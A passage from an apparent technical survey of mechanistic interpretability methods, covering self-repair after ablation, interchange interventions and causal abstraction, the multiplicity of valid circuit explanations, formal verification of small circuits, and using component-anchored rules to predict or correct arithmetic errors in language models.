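Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, $y$ is always 0, so the component never influenced the output. Under self-repair, $y$ is always $u$, and the component supplies all of it in a normal run.

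#### Where the compensation comes from

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurements to single attention heads and general text. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

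Some of this comes from normalisation and involves no response by any later head or neuron. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the stream's size before and after the ablation. For a head in a model's last layer, with no other component after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the stream by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is -0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as a rough indication.

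A second source of self-repair is erasure. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this repair in any one case, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain it.

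Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that most apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the signal before anyone ablates anything. Between a dose of 1 (the normal run) and a dose of -1 (the activation from the opposite statement), they model a later component's contribution to the verdict as a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

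A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$. For example, with $\mathrm{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1.5$, it contributes -1 in the normal run, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of -1. Someone who compared only the normal run with the dose of -1 might think the component had started compensating for the intervention, although its contribution is the same linear function of the dose throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses between them fairly well. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, but weaker evidence for one explanation of all self-repair, because they studied a single true-or-false task and selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related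 to truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their task, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure, so the balance between causes probably depends on the task and the component.

Opposition between components is also common in normal runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, what each layer adds to the residual stream tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions is about -0.2, so if they have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction with it. Qwen2 is one of the five families, and the effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Most of MechaRule's strongest agonists in Qwen2-7B are in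 layers 3 and 4, so their flip rates may partly depend on how the next layer responds.

#### How repair changes with model size

Gupta and colleagues measured repair in Pythia models of different sizes, using sentences in which the model has to name the right person. They ablated retrieval heads, which copy the right name from the sentence. Later copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give, lower it less when the retrieval heads are gone. Other later heads and MLP layers may contribute more than they did before the ablation.

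They then repeated the ablation while holding the copy-suppression heads and the most responsive backup heads at their normal outputs. The table gives the results in logits. A negative loss means the right name's lead over the wrong one grew.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Lead lost when later heads can respond | Lead lost when selected heads are held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | -0.067 | 0.728 |
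| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | -0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In Pythia-410M, an ordinary ablation would make the retrieval heads appear to slightly hinder the right answer, but holding the later heads fixed shows that the retrieval heads contribute about 0.7 logits to it. Repair is weaker in Pythia-12B, where the final lead falls by more than two thirds of the removed contribution. Gupta and colleagues also found that repair declines with model size in another model family, but only for this task.

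Models can compensate for ablated coordinates, which makes ablation results hard to compare between models. MechaRule found 40 arithmetic agonists in Qwen2-1.5B and 135 in Qwen2-7B. The larger model may rely on more individual coordinates, or it may compensate less when one is missing. Flip counts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

#### Consequences for anchored rules

Repair by later layers can also determine which rule fits. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit on every sum, and a coordinate contributes 2 logits to that lead. Suppose also that when the coordinate is ablated, later layers restore 30% of the loss if the second operand ends in 0 and 70% otherwise. With 70% restored, the lead is 1 - 2 + 1.4 = 0.4, and the answer stays right. With 30% restored, the lead is 1 - 2 + 0.6 = -0.4, and the answer becomes wrong. The anchored rule "second operand ends in 0" then predicts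 every flip, but it describes where later layers compensate weakly, because the coordinate contributes equally to all sums.

Repeating the ablation with later components held at their normal activations would reveal this compensation, because the model would then get the other sums wrong too. However, holding those components fixed creates another unnatural combination of activations. It is best to report both results, because the ordinary ablation measures how much the model's answer depends on the coordinate after any compensation, while the second estimates what the coordinate normally contributes.

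### Several roles in one coordinate

A write coordinate adds up contributions from every neuron in its layer, so we have little reason to expect it to have only one role. Suppose one neuron's contribution supports sums whose second operand ends in 0, and another's supports subtractions with results below 20. Ablation removes both contributions because it replaces the total. RuleSHAP could then produce the rule "second operand ends in 0 OR (the operator is minus AND the result is below 20)".

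This rule could predict every flip and have an MCC of 1, but a reader might mistake it for one heuristic with a peculiar trigger. Clauses that seem unrelated suggest separate roles but don't prove them, because a single trigger that the vocabulary can't express, such as a carry, may also take several clauses to approximate. If the vocabulary can describe the trigger for one role but not for another, the unexplained flips may lower the MCC enough that the coordinate fails the test.

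Because the layer adds up contributions from individual neurons, one can try to separate the coordinate's roles by replacing a single neuron's contribution, $a_n v_{n,j}$, with its average and leaving the others unchanged. If replacing one contribution flips sums covered by the first clause and replacing another flips those covered by the second, the coordinate combines two functions. If no single replacement flips anything, the contributions may be spread across too many neurons for this test.

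Different later components may also use the same coordinate for different purposes. A path cut removes a component's output from the input of selected later components only. Gupta and colleagues found that fully ablating the retrieval heads in Pythia-410M increased the contribution of selected backup heads, but cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to those backup heads did not. The backup heads were therefore probably responding to changes that reached them through other components. A series of path cuts on a write coordinate could show whether the sums in each clause depend on different later layers.

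The nine coordinates shared by arithmetic and harmful requests would be good candidates for testing on unrelated text. If ablating one of them barely affects that text, its effect on the two tasks is more likely to come from a specific role in each than from general damage to the model.

### Removed suppressors

Ablating a coordinate can turn a wrong answer right even if the coordinate isn't part of the model's mechanism for addition. Suppose a model answers "147 + 36 =" with 173, which has a logit of 10.5, while the correct answer, 183, has a logit of 10. One coordinate adds 1 logit to 173. Ablating it lowers the logit of 173 to 9.5, so the model now answers 183, even though whatever produces support for 183 works as it did before.

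The coordinate could also have lowered the logit of 183 directly. Components that suppress a leading answer are common enough to make this plausible. Gupta and colleagues report that two copy-suppression heads in Pythia-410M reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of its normal size. In Pythia-12B, the reduction is about 0.2 logits, or 5%.

Suppressors are also difficult to describe with rules about the prompt. McGrath and colleagues warn that MLP layers that erase earlier signals may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. An anchored rule for such a component might be that ablating it corrects the model's answer when the sum is between 150 and 180. But the component might respond only to how strongly the model favours an answer, and that range might just be where its response tends to cause errors.

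Ablating a component can improve a model's output even when that component was helping. In Pythia-1B, the ablated retrieval heads directly contributed about 0.8 logits in favor of the right name, but ablating them increased that name's lead by 0.226 logits because later components more than compensated. A wrong answer could become right in the same way, so the number of errors that ablation corrects is a poor guide to how many components normally cause errors.

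Tracking the two answers' logits separately helps tell these cases apart. Since only differences between logits affect the model's choice, one should first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues do. If the logit of 173 falls and that of 183 stays the same, the ablation removed support for a competitor. If the logit of 183 rises, holding later components at their normal activations shows whether the coordinate had been suppressing it or those components overcompensated. If the model writes one digit at a time, the logits should be compared at the second digit, where 173 and 183 first differ.

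### Errors, symptoms and checks

| Error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking general damage for a specific mechanism | Ablation flips nearly all inputs, whether or not the rule covers them | Measure the loss on unrelated text, and ask the model to copy numbers |
| Crediting many agonists with the effect of one | Union coverage is hardly higher than the flip rate of the broadest coordinate | Recalculate coverage without the broadest coordinates |
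| Missing redundant components | A group flips many inputs, but neither half of it does | Ablate pairs, or ablate the group and restore one member at a time |
| Underestimating a component because of self-repair | The direct contribution is large, but ablation has little effect | Repeat the ablation with later components held at their normal activations |
| Treating several roles as one trigger | The rule joins unrelated clauses, or the coordinate matters in unrelated tasks | Replace individual neurons' terms, and cut paths to different later layers |
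| Mistaking a removed suppressor for part of the mechanism for right answers | Ablation turns wrong answers right | Track the logits of the right answer and the former wrong answer separately |

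## Testing whether the model computes the rule

Ablating a component that holds the carry in an addition should cause errors in some sums, but ablating components with other functions can too. A more informative experiment changes the carry that the component holds and checks whether the model produces the answer that the new carry implies.

Suppose a model adds column by column, and one component is supposed to pass the carry from the units column to the tens column. On "23 + 14 =" there is no carry and the model answers 37. On "28 + 15 =" the units add up to 13, so there is a carry. Researchers run the model on both prompts, then run it on "23 + 14 =" again with the component's activation copied in from "28 + 15 =". The units digit should still be 7, but the tens column should now add 2, 1 and a carry of 1, giving 47, which is wrong for both sums. If the researchers ablated the component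 instead, they could predict only that the answer may go wrong, and on "23 + 14 =" it might not, because that sum has no carry.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that different hypotheses about the component predict different wrong answers, especially if the activation comes from more than one sum:

| What the component holds | Answer to 23 + 14 after copying from 28 + 15 | Answer after copying from 58 + 36 |
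|---|---|---|
| The carry | 47 | 47 |
| The units digit of the result | 33 | 34 |
| The carry and the units digit of the result | 43 | 44 |
| The whole result | 43 | 94 |
| Nothing the model uses | 37 | 37 |

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. If $N$ is the network, $P$ the program it is supposed to follow, $c$ the component and $V$ the program's variable, then over a set $D$ of pairs of prompts,

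$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf 1\big[N(x;\,c\leftarrow c(x'))=P(x;\,V\leftarrow V(x'))\big].$$

A high IIA can be weaker evidence than it looks, because even a component that the model ignores would score about 0.5 if the model adds correctly. With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry out of the units column, so about half of all pairs have the same carry, and for those pairs the intervention is predicted to leave the answer unchanged. It is better to report IIA separately for pairs whose carries differ.

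### A carry in a small transformer

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, ran this test on a two-layer transformer they had trained to add 1 to a binary number, as in 1011 + 1 = 1100. The program they tested has three variables for each output position: the corresponding input bit, a carry that is 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and the output bit, which is the input bit flipped if there is a carry.

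They didn't assume that the carry occupies any particular neuron or coordinate. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activation space in which a few of the rotated coordinates behave like the variable. If the columns of $R$ are those few directions, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the two prompts, the swap is

$$\tilde h=h+RR^{\top}(h'-h).$$

It replaces the part of $h$ that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The choice of axes doesn't matter here, though it matters a lot for write coordinates.

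Lu and colleagues found an IIA of 0.98 for the retrieved bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. Deliberately wrong programs scored about 0.5, which is chance for a yes-or-no variable. The output score is the least informative, since any model that gets the bit right must hold it somewhere before producing it. The carry score is better evidence because a model could produce correct bits without representing the carry. During training, the scores stayed near chance while the model had only memorised its training examples and rose above 0.95 when it began to get new examples right.

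This was a tiny model trained on one task, for which theory already supplied a program. MechaRule's surrogate rules don't include such a program. The rule "The model gets the sum right when the second operand ends in 0" can't be used to predict the result of a swap, because it doesn't specify which answer the model should give afterwards. One would first have to propose a program such as "if the second operand ends in 0, copy the first operand's units digit into the result". Copying the component from "212 + 60 =" into "147 + 36 =" should then change the final digit from 3 to 7. The program also has to specify whether the component cancels the carry, which determines whether the answer becomes 177 or 187.

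A swap could also help determine whether a detector for "ends in 0" is a standalone heuristic or one of ten digit detectors, a question *Modular Arithmetic* raised. If it is one of ten, a group of components should together hold the second operand's units digit. Copying the whole group from "212 + 65 =" into "147 + 36 =" should then make the model add 35 and answer 182. A heuristic for round numbers alone would be inactive on both sums, so copying it would change nothing.

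### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

During an interchange intervention, the rest of the model runs normally, so the answer may still depend on components that the hypothesis leaves out. A sufficiency test checks for this by neutralising everything outside the circuit, as researchers do when they measure faithfulness. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, the test would keep MechaRule's 135 agonists and fix the other 100,217 write coordinates at their averages. Sovrano and colleagues don't claim that the model could still add under those conditions.

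A necessary part of a circuit may not be sufficient, since the circuit may need several parts at once. A sufficient circuit may also be unnecessary, because a redundant copy may do the same job. A large enough circuit will pass a sufficiency test trivially, as the whole model does, and even a small circuit that passes may use some method other than the proposed rule.

Causal scrubbing tests a proposed rule by replacing each of the model's activations with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. If a component holds only the carry, its activation on "23 + 14 =" can come from "41 + 52 =", which has no carry either. Components that are supposed to hold the tens digits can take their activations from another sum with the same tens digits, and components outside the hypothesis can take theirs from random sums. The model should still answer 37 after these replacements.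 *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) compares its own approach with causal scrubbing, among others.

An interchange changes the carry and should produce a new answer, while scrubbing keeps the carry and changes everything that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis. Scrubbing is good at rejecting hypotheses that omit something but poor at rejecting those that include too much. If someone claims that the component holds both operands in full, the only equivalent input is the original sum, so the replacement changes nothing and the claim can't fail the test.

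### When a program matches a network

These tests are partial checks of a relation called causal abstraction. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two give corresponding results. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the program, and let the intervention $I$ on the network correspond to $I'$ on the program. Then

$$\tau\big(N\text{ under }I\big)=P\text{ under }I'.$$

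Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the program's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the values that arise on real inputs.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. For example, a program might have variables $u$ and $v$ while the network stores $u+v$ and $u-v$. Every change to $u$ corresponds to some change to the two stored numbers, so the agreement can be exact even though neither number is $u$. A constructive causal abstraction therefore also requires dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each program variable and one for leftovers, with each program variable readable from its own block. Claiming that a particular component computes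 a condition requires this stronger version.

#### Four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues take a related approach, borrowed from program analysis. They divide the network and the proposed program into matching successive stages. For each stage, they need a way to read the program's value from the network's activations and a way to write a program value back as an activation. The interpretation must satisfy each of four axioms on all but a small share of inputs.

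1. Prefix equivalence: the value read from the network after a stage is the value that the program has computed from the input by then.
2. Component equivalence: if one reads the value before a stage and applies the program's version of that stage, the result is the value read from the network afterwards.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the program does all the work up to a stage and one writes its value into the network, the network still gives its original output.
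4. Component replaceability: the same is true if the program replaces only that one stage.

Single ablations don't test any of these axioms, because a researcher can remove a value without stating what it was. The first two axioms concern what one can read from the activations, much as a probe does, and the last two test whether the network still works when the program's values replace its own. Checking both single stages and whole prefixes matters because errors can add up across stages. Three stages that each fail on 4% of inputs could together fail on up to 12%.

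Replaceability is hard to satisfy if the written value replaces the network's entire state at that point. Suppose the program has reduced "29 + 18 =" to tens digits of 2 and 1, a units digit of 7 and a carry. The activation written back contains only those values, so if the network also relied on the original operands, it may no longer answer 47. Meeting this requirement in a language model would mean accounting for the whole residual stream, which is far more than tying a rule to one coordinate. Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to decide whether a simple kind of logical formula can be satisfied. On their interpretation, it first parses the formula and then tries the possible assignments of true and false.

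### Many explanations can pass

More than one program might pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

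They searched in two directions. First, they started from the network and ran every possible circuit on its own, a strict sufficiency test, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, with each gate consistent with the neurons before it. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms matched, in a total of 159 ways, not counting mappings contained in larger ones.

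One neuron can have several readings, depending on the cut-off applied to its activation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

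Some of these counts exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit leaves it perfect, so some of the 85 may be larger versions of others. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, whereas an explanation of addition up to 299 has to fit 90,000 sums. But the search left out many possible explanations, including gates spread over several neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

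Simplicity, measured by sparsity, didn't single out one candidate explanation in these experiments, and a difference of one neuron would be a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The choice of mapping between network and program can make the tests even easier to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any one-to-one function, however complicated, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. Their theorem has five assumptions:

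- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every input produces a different state in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows roughly why this works. If every sum produces a different internal state, a flexible mapping can identify the sum from the state, compute whether that sum has a carry, and output the result as the network's carry variable. When the test changes the carry, the mapping can select a state from which the later layers happen to answer 47, even if the network never represented a carry.

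The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They tested Pythia language models on naming the right person in a sentence about two people. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a non-linear mapping, the match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer mapping had near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Since a random network has no algorithm for naming people, the mapping must have done most of the computation.

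With linear mappings, IIA followed the model's own performance more closely than with the non-linear mapping, and it came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The non-linear mapping also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. Researchers can therefore check a mapping by repeating the search on a network with random weights and by testing the mapping on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it.

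#### Restricting the mapping

One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in DAS. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. This gives some support for the restriction, but researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which would miss non-linear variables. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only where there is reason to think that the model encodes the feature linearly.

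Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable under test. In one experiment, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

An invented example shows how a single direction can produce this effect. Suppose coordinate $a$ equals 2 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but later layers do not use it. Coordinate $b$ is 0 on every real sum, but later layers would add any nonzero value to the tens digit. The carry that the model actually uses is stored elsewhere. A search might return the direction halfway between the two coordinates, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activations $(a,b)$ are $(0,0)$ on "23 + 14 =" and $(2,0)$ on "28 + 15 =". Replacing the first sum's component along this direction with the second's changes its activations to $(1,1)$, and the model answers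 47 instead of 37. The reverse swap changes the second sum's activations to $(1,-1)$, and the model answers 33 instead of 43. Both answers match the prediction.

The hypothesis passes the test in both directions, although the model never uses $a$ or $b$ to carry. Copying both coordinates in full reveals the error, because a genuine carry direction should still work when one copies a larger space that contains it. Here the full copy gives $(2,0)$, so $b$ stays at 0 and the answer stays at 37.

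Tighter restrictions reduce this risk, but they can also make the search fail. *Parasite Features* found that plain rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive mapping. A search limited to rotations can therefore fail even if the model has the variable, while success with a more flexible mapping needs further checks.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

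Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each one serves its purpose. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two accounts of how a model carries digits both predict what happens when someone alters a component, either may be good enough to guide such changes.

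Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that each model has a single ideal explanation, given by its internal computation. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations layer by layer, which rules out programs that reach the right answer by a different computation. But comparing the two still requires a mapping, because a carry in an addition program is a 0 or a 1 and an activation is a vector. An explanation that reproduced every activation without a mapping would be about as complicated as the network.

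The choice between these views matters less when the rival explanations make different predictions, because researchers can test them. For example, "the model carries" and "the model recognises round numbers" predict different results for many swaps. The pragmatic view is most convincing for explanations whose predictions still match after a wide range of such tests. It does little to justify stopping at the first explanation that passes, because an untested rival might imply that a different component needs repair.

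### Circuits that depend on the sample

A discovery method may return a different circuit when the set of prompts changes slightly, just as it may with a different ablation. *Certified Circuits* addresses this sensitivity to the prompts by running any given discovery method on many random subsamples of the data. It keeps a component only if that component would still be included after a limited number of changes to the data set. In tests on image models and GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than the baselines.

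These are the best cases, but they suggest that some components in ordinary circuits were included because of the particular sample. The same procedure would suit MechaRule, which estimates strength from at most 64 inputs per group. However, the guarantee applies to the discovery method's decision, so the procedure would certify a mistake that the method makes on every subsample.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, not only at the tested points.

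### Proofs on bounded inputs

*The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that interpretability needs formal methods because only they can support claims about every case in a bounded domain without sampling. So far, researchers have proved such claims for very small circuits.

*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) uses a four-step method to turn a circuit into a short Python program and try to prove that the two agree. One of its examples is a circuit that determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit comes from models studied in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which describes a circuit for this task with five residual channels, two MLP neurons and a small part of one attention layer.

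1. Take the circuit and treat it as a function from token sequences to decisions.
2. Train a tiny stand-in network to match the circuit on every input in a bounded domain, typically sequences of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet.
3. Search for candidate programs built from templates such as counters and toggles.
4. Ask a solver, a program that reasons about logical and arithmetic constraints, for an input on which the candidate and the stand-in disagree. The solver either finds one, which rules out the candidate, or proves that none exists.

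The proof covers all 1,048,576 sequences of length ten that four possible tokens allow, but not sequences of length eleven. The solver examines the stand-in rather than the circuit, so applying the proof to the circuit depends on the two having matched on the whole domain. Most importantly for grounded rules, the proof is only about outputs, so the circuit could still reach its answers by different steps, as with any surrogate.

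Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves more than agreement. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, the solver also confirmed that every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one input, that irrelevant changes to the input don't affect the decision, and that small disturbances to the final internal state don't either. Each task had only 128 inputs, so running them all would have been enough to check agreement. The solver is more useful for disturbances, because there are infinitely many. If the right token leads by a margin $m$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the vectors that convert the final state into the two tokens' logits, no disturbance of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate can change the decision as long as

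$$m>\epsilon\,\lVert u-u'\rVert_1 .$$

For example, if the margin is 2 and the absolute differences between the two vectors add up to 100, the decision is safe for any $\epsilon$ below 0.02.

Extending this to a model the size of GPT-2 small required rebuilding the model. Somani replaced its attention and activation functions with ones that a solver can handle, removed the normalisation layers, and installed hand-restricted programs in place of the relevant attention heads. The resulting three-connection circuit for quotation marks passed all the tests on 1,280 prompts. Somani states that the proof applies to this constructed model, not the original. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the same algorithm with different symbols, but the only circuit that was exactly right on that task kept all 144 attention heads. Smaller circuits were repeatedly almost right but failed on some prompts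 outside the data used to extract them.

In the smaller experiments, Somani replaced an attention head with a program, then retrained the model to restore its performance. The retrained model performed well again, but it bypassed the program. Anyone who had checked only the model's answers, or only that the program was present, would have wrongly concluded that the model was using it. To make the model rely on the program, Somani had to use a stronger training objective, which penalised the model for succeeding with the program disabled.

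For addition of two numbers from 0 to 299, researchers could run all 90,000 sums and check a rule's predictions without a solver, or check a proposed carry on a very large number of swaps. The difficulty is finding a program precise enough to test and a mapping simple enough that success reflects the model.

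## Using a grounded rule to predict, repair or audit

A rule can help someone predict which prompts a model will get wrong, correct those answers, or judge whether the model is fit for a particular job. These uses depend on different claims about the rule, and most don't require showing that the model computes it.

### Predicting which inputs depend on a component

A surrogate rule is enough to predict whether a model will get "147 + 36 =" right, because this requires only the prediction claim. Predicting whether the outcome depends on a particular component requires the anchoring claim, and therefore an anchored rule. Suppose engineers expect that storing a model at lower numerical precision will disturb one write coordinate. They can use a rule anchored to that coordinate to choose which prompts to retest, although rounding may not have the same effect as ablation.

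Sovrano and colleagues note that an anchored rule can also act as a gate that determines, before the model answers, whether to ablate the coordinate. This works in a single pass only if the rule uses properties of the prompt, because checking a predicate about the model's original answer requires generating that answer first.

Using a gate to correct errors is also difficult because a rule for when ablation turns wrong answers right assumes that the answer would have been wrong, which nobody knows before the model answers. One would have to add a surrogate rule that predicts failure, or refit the anchored rule on right and wrong answers together. Arithmetic is also an odd task for a gate, because a program has to compute the result to check whether it is between 175 and 200. Gates are more valuable for tasks where the condition is easy to check but the answer is hard to compute.

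Before relying on such a rule, one should ablate the component on a sample of new inputs, including some the rule doesn't flag. This shows how many flagged inputs flip and how many flips the rule misses. The share of flags that are correct, like the MCC, falls as flips become rarer, so the sample should resemble the prompts the model will receive in use.

The relation between the condition and the component can change too. MechaRule's operands only go up to 299, and a model may handle four-digit numbers with other components. Barez and colleagues warn that tools based on a model's internals can fail silently, because a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change behaviour) raises no error when it stops working. A gate would likewise keep flagging round numbers when they no longer matter. Periodically repeating the ablation on a random sample would reveal this. For example,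 if none of 300 unflagged prompts flips, the flip rate among unflagged prompts is probably below 1%.

Retraining the model can also make a rule outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and extracted circuits repeatedly during training. The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Attention components changed more than MLP components, so rules anchored to MLP outputs may last longer than rules anchored to attention heads. Any rule still needs retesting after an update.

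### What it means to correct 72.8% of errors

According to Sovrano and colleagues, ablating agonists can correct 72.8% of wrong arithmetic answers in Qwen2-7B, 48.6% in Qwen2-1.5B and 11.7% in GPT-J. These figures are union coverage, so for Qwen2-7B a wrong answer counts as corrected if ablating any one of the 135 agonists, on its own, gives the right answer. Even if each ablation corrected only a random 1% of the errors, the Qwen2-7B figure would be 74%, so a useful comparison would be 135 random disturbances of similar size.

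The results for smaller sets of coordinates are more modest. One coordinate in layer 12 of Qwen2-7B corrected 29% of the wrong answers that the splitter rule covered and 7% of those it didn't cover. When Sovrano and colleagues counted only agonists whose anchored rules passed on all the data, union coverage fell to 50.1%. Even a chooser that always picked the best of these agonists could therefore correct only about half of the errors.

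Sovrano and colleagues suggest that stronger models make more near misses, which are easier to correct. This would explain why the figure rises with the model's accuracy. It would also mean that many corrections shift a close decision rather than fix a fault in the model's arithmetic.

#### Choosing the ablation in advance

Suppose a model gets 100 sums wrong and 100 right, and a search has found three agonists, A, B and C. Ablating A corrects 30 of the wrong answers and spoils 10 of the right ones. Ablating B corrects 25 and spoils 20, and ablating C corrects 20 and spoils 40. More than one ablation corrects some of the same answers, so the three correct 60 different answers in total, and union coverage is 60%.

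A perfect chooser selects ablations based on which answers are wrong and which ablation corrects each one. A rule-based chooser uses only the prompt, and ablates the agonist whose rule applies, if any. Suppose that following A's rule corrects 24 wrong answers and makes 4 correct answers wrong, while the counts are 15 and 5 for B's rule and 8 and 10 for C's. Suppose also that at most one rule applies to each sum.

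| Policy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect chooser | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| Rules for A, B and C | 47 | 19 | 128 |
| Rules for A and B only | 39 | 9 | 130 |
| Always ablate A | 30 | 10 | 120 |
| Always ablate B | 25 | 20 | 105 |
| Always ablate C | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The rules recover about half of the perfect chooser's gain. Dropping C's rule improves the result slightly, even though including C can never reduce union coverage.

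Real models rarely get exactly half of their sums right. If a model's accuracy is $p$, and an ablation corrects a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, the ablation helps only if

$$(1-p)f>p\,s .$$

Qwen2-7B gets 71.8% of MechaRule's sums right, so an ablation raises accuracy only if it corrects errors at more than about 2.5 times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong. At that accuracy, always ablating A would gain 1.3 percentage points, and always ablating B would lose 7.3. Judging the coordinate in layer 12 therefore requires knowing how many right answers become wrong when it is ablated, as well as the 29% and 7%. Choosing perfectly among all 135 agonists would raise the model's accuracy to about 92%, but the experiments don't test any way to do this.

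This kind of repair requires the anchoring claim to hold for ablations that turn wrong answers right. It also requires measuring how much those ablations damage right answers. The coordinate doesn't have to compute the rule's condition.

#### A gate that worked

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested a complete gate, but used probes instead of readable rules. Their agent sees a list of three items and a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The models often ask which item the user means even when only one fits. Two probes use the activations to estimate whether the request is clear and whether the model is about to ask a question. If both results are positive, the gate shifts the activation along one direction at the last prompt token.

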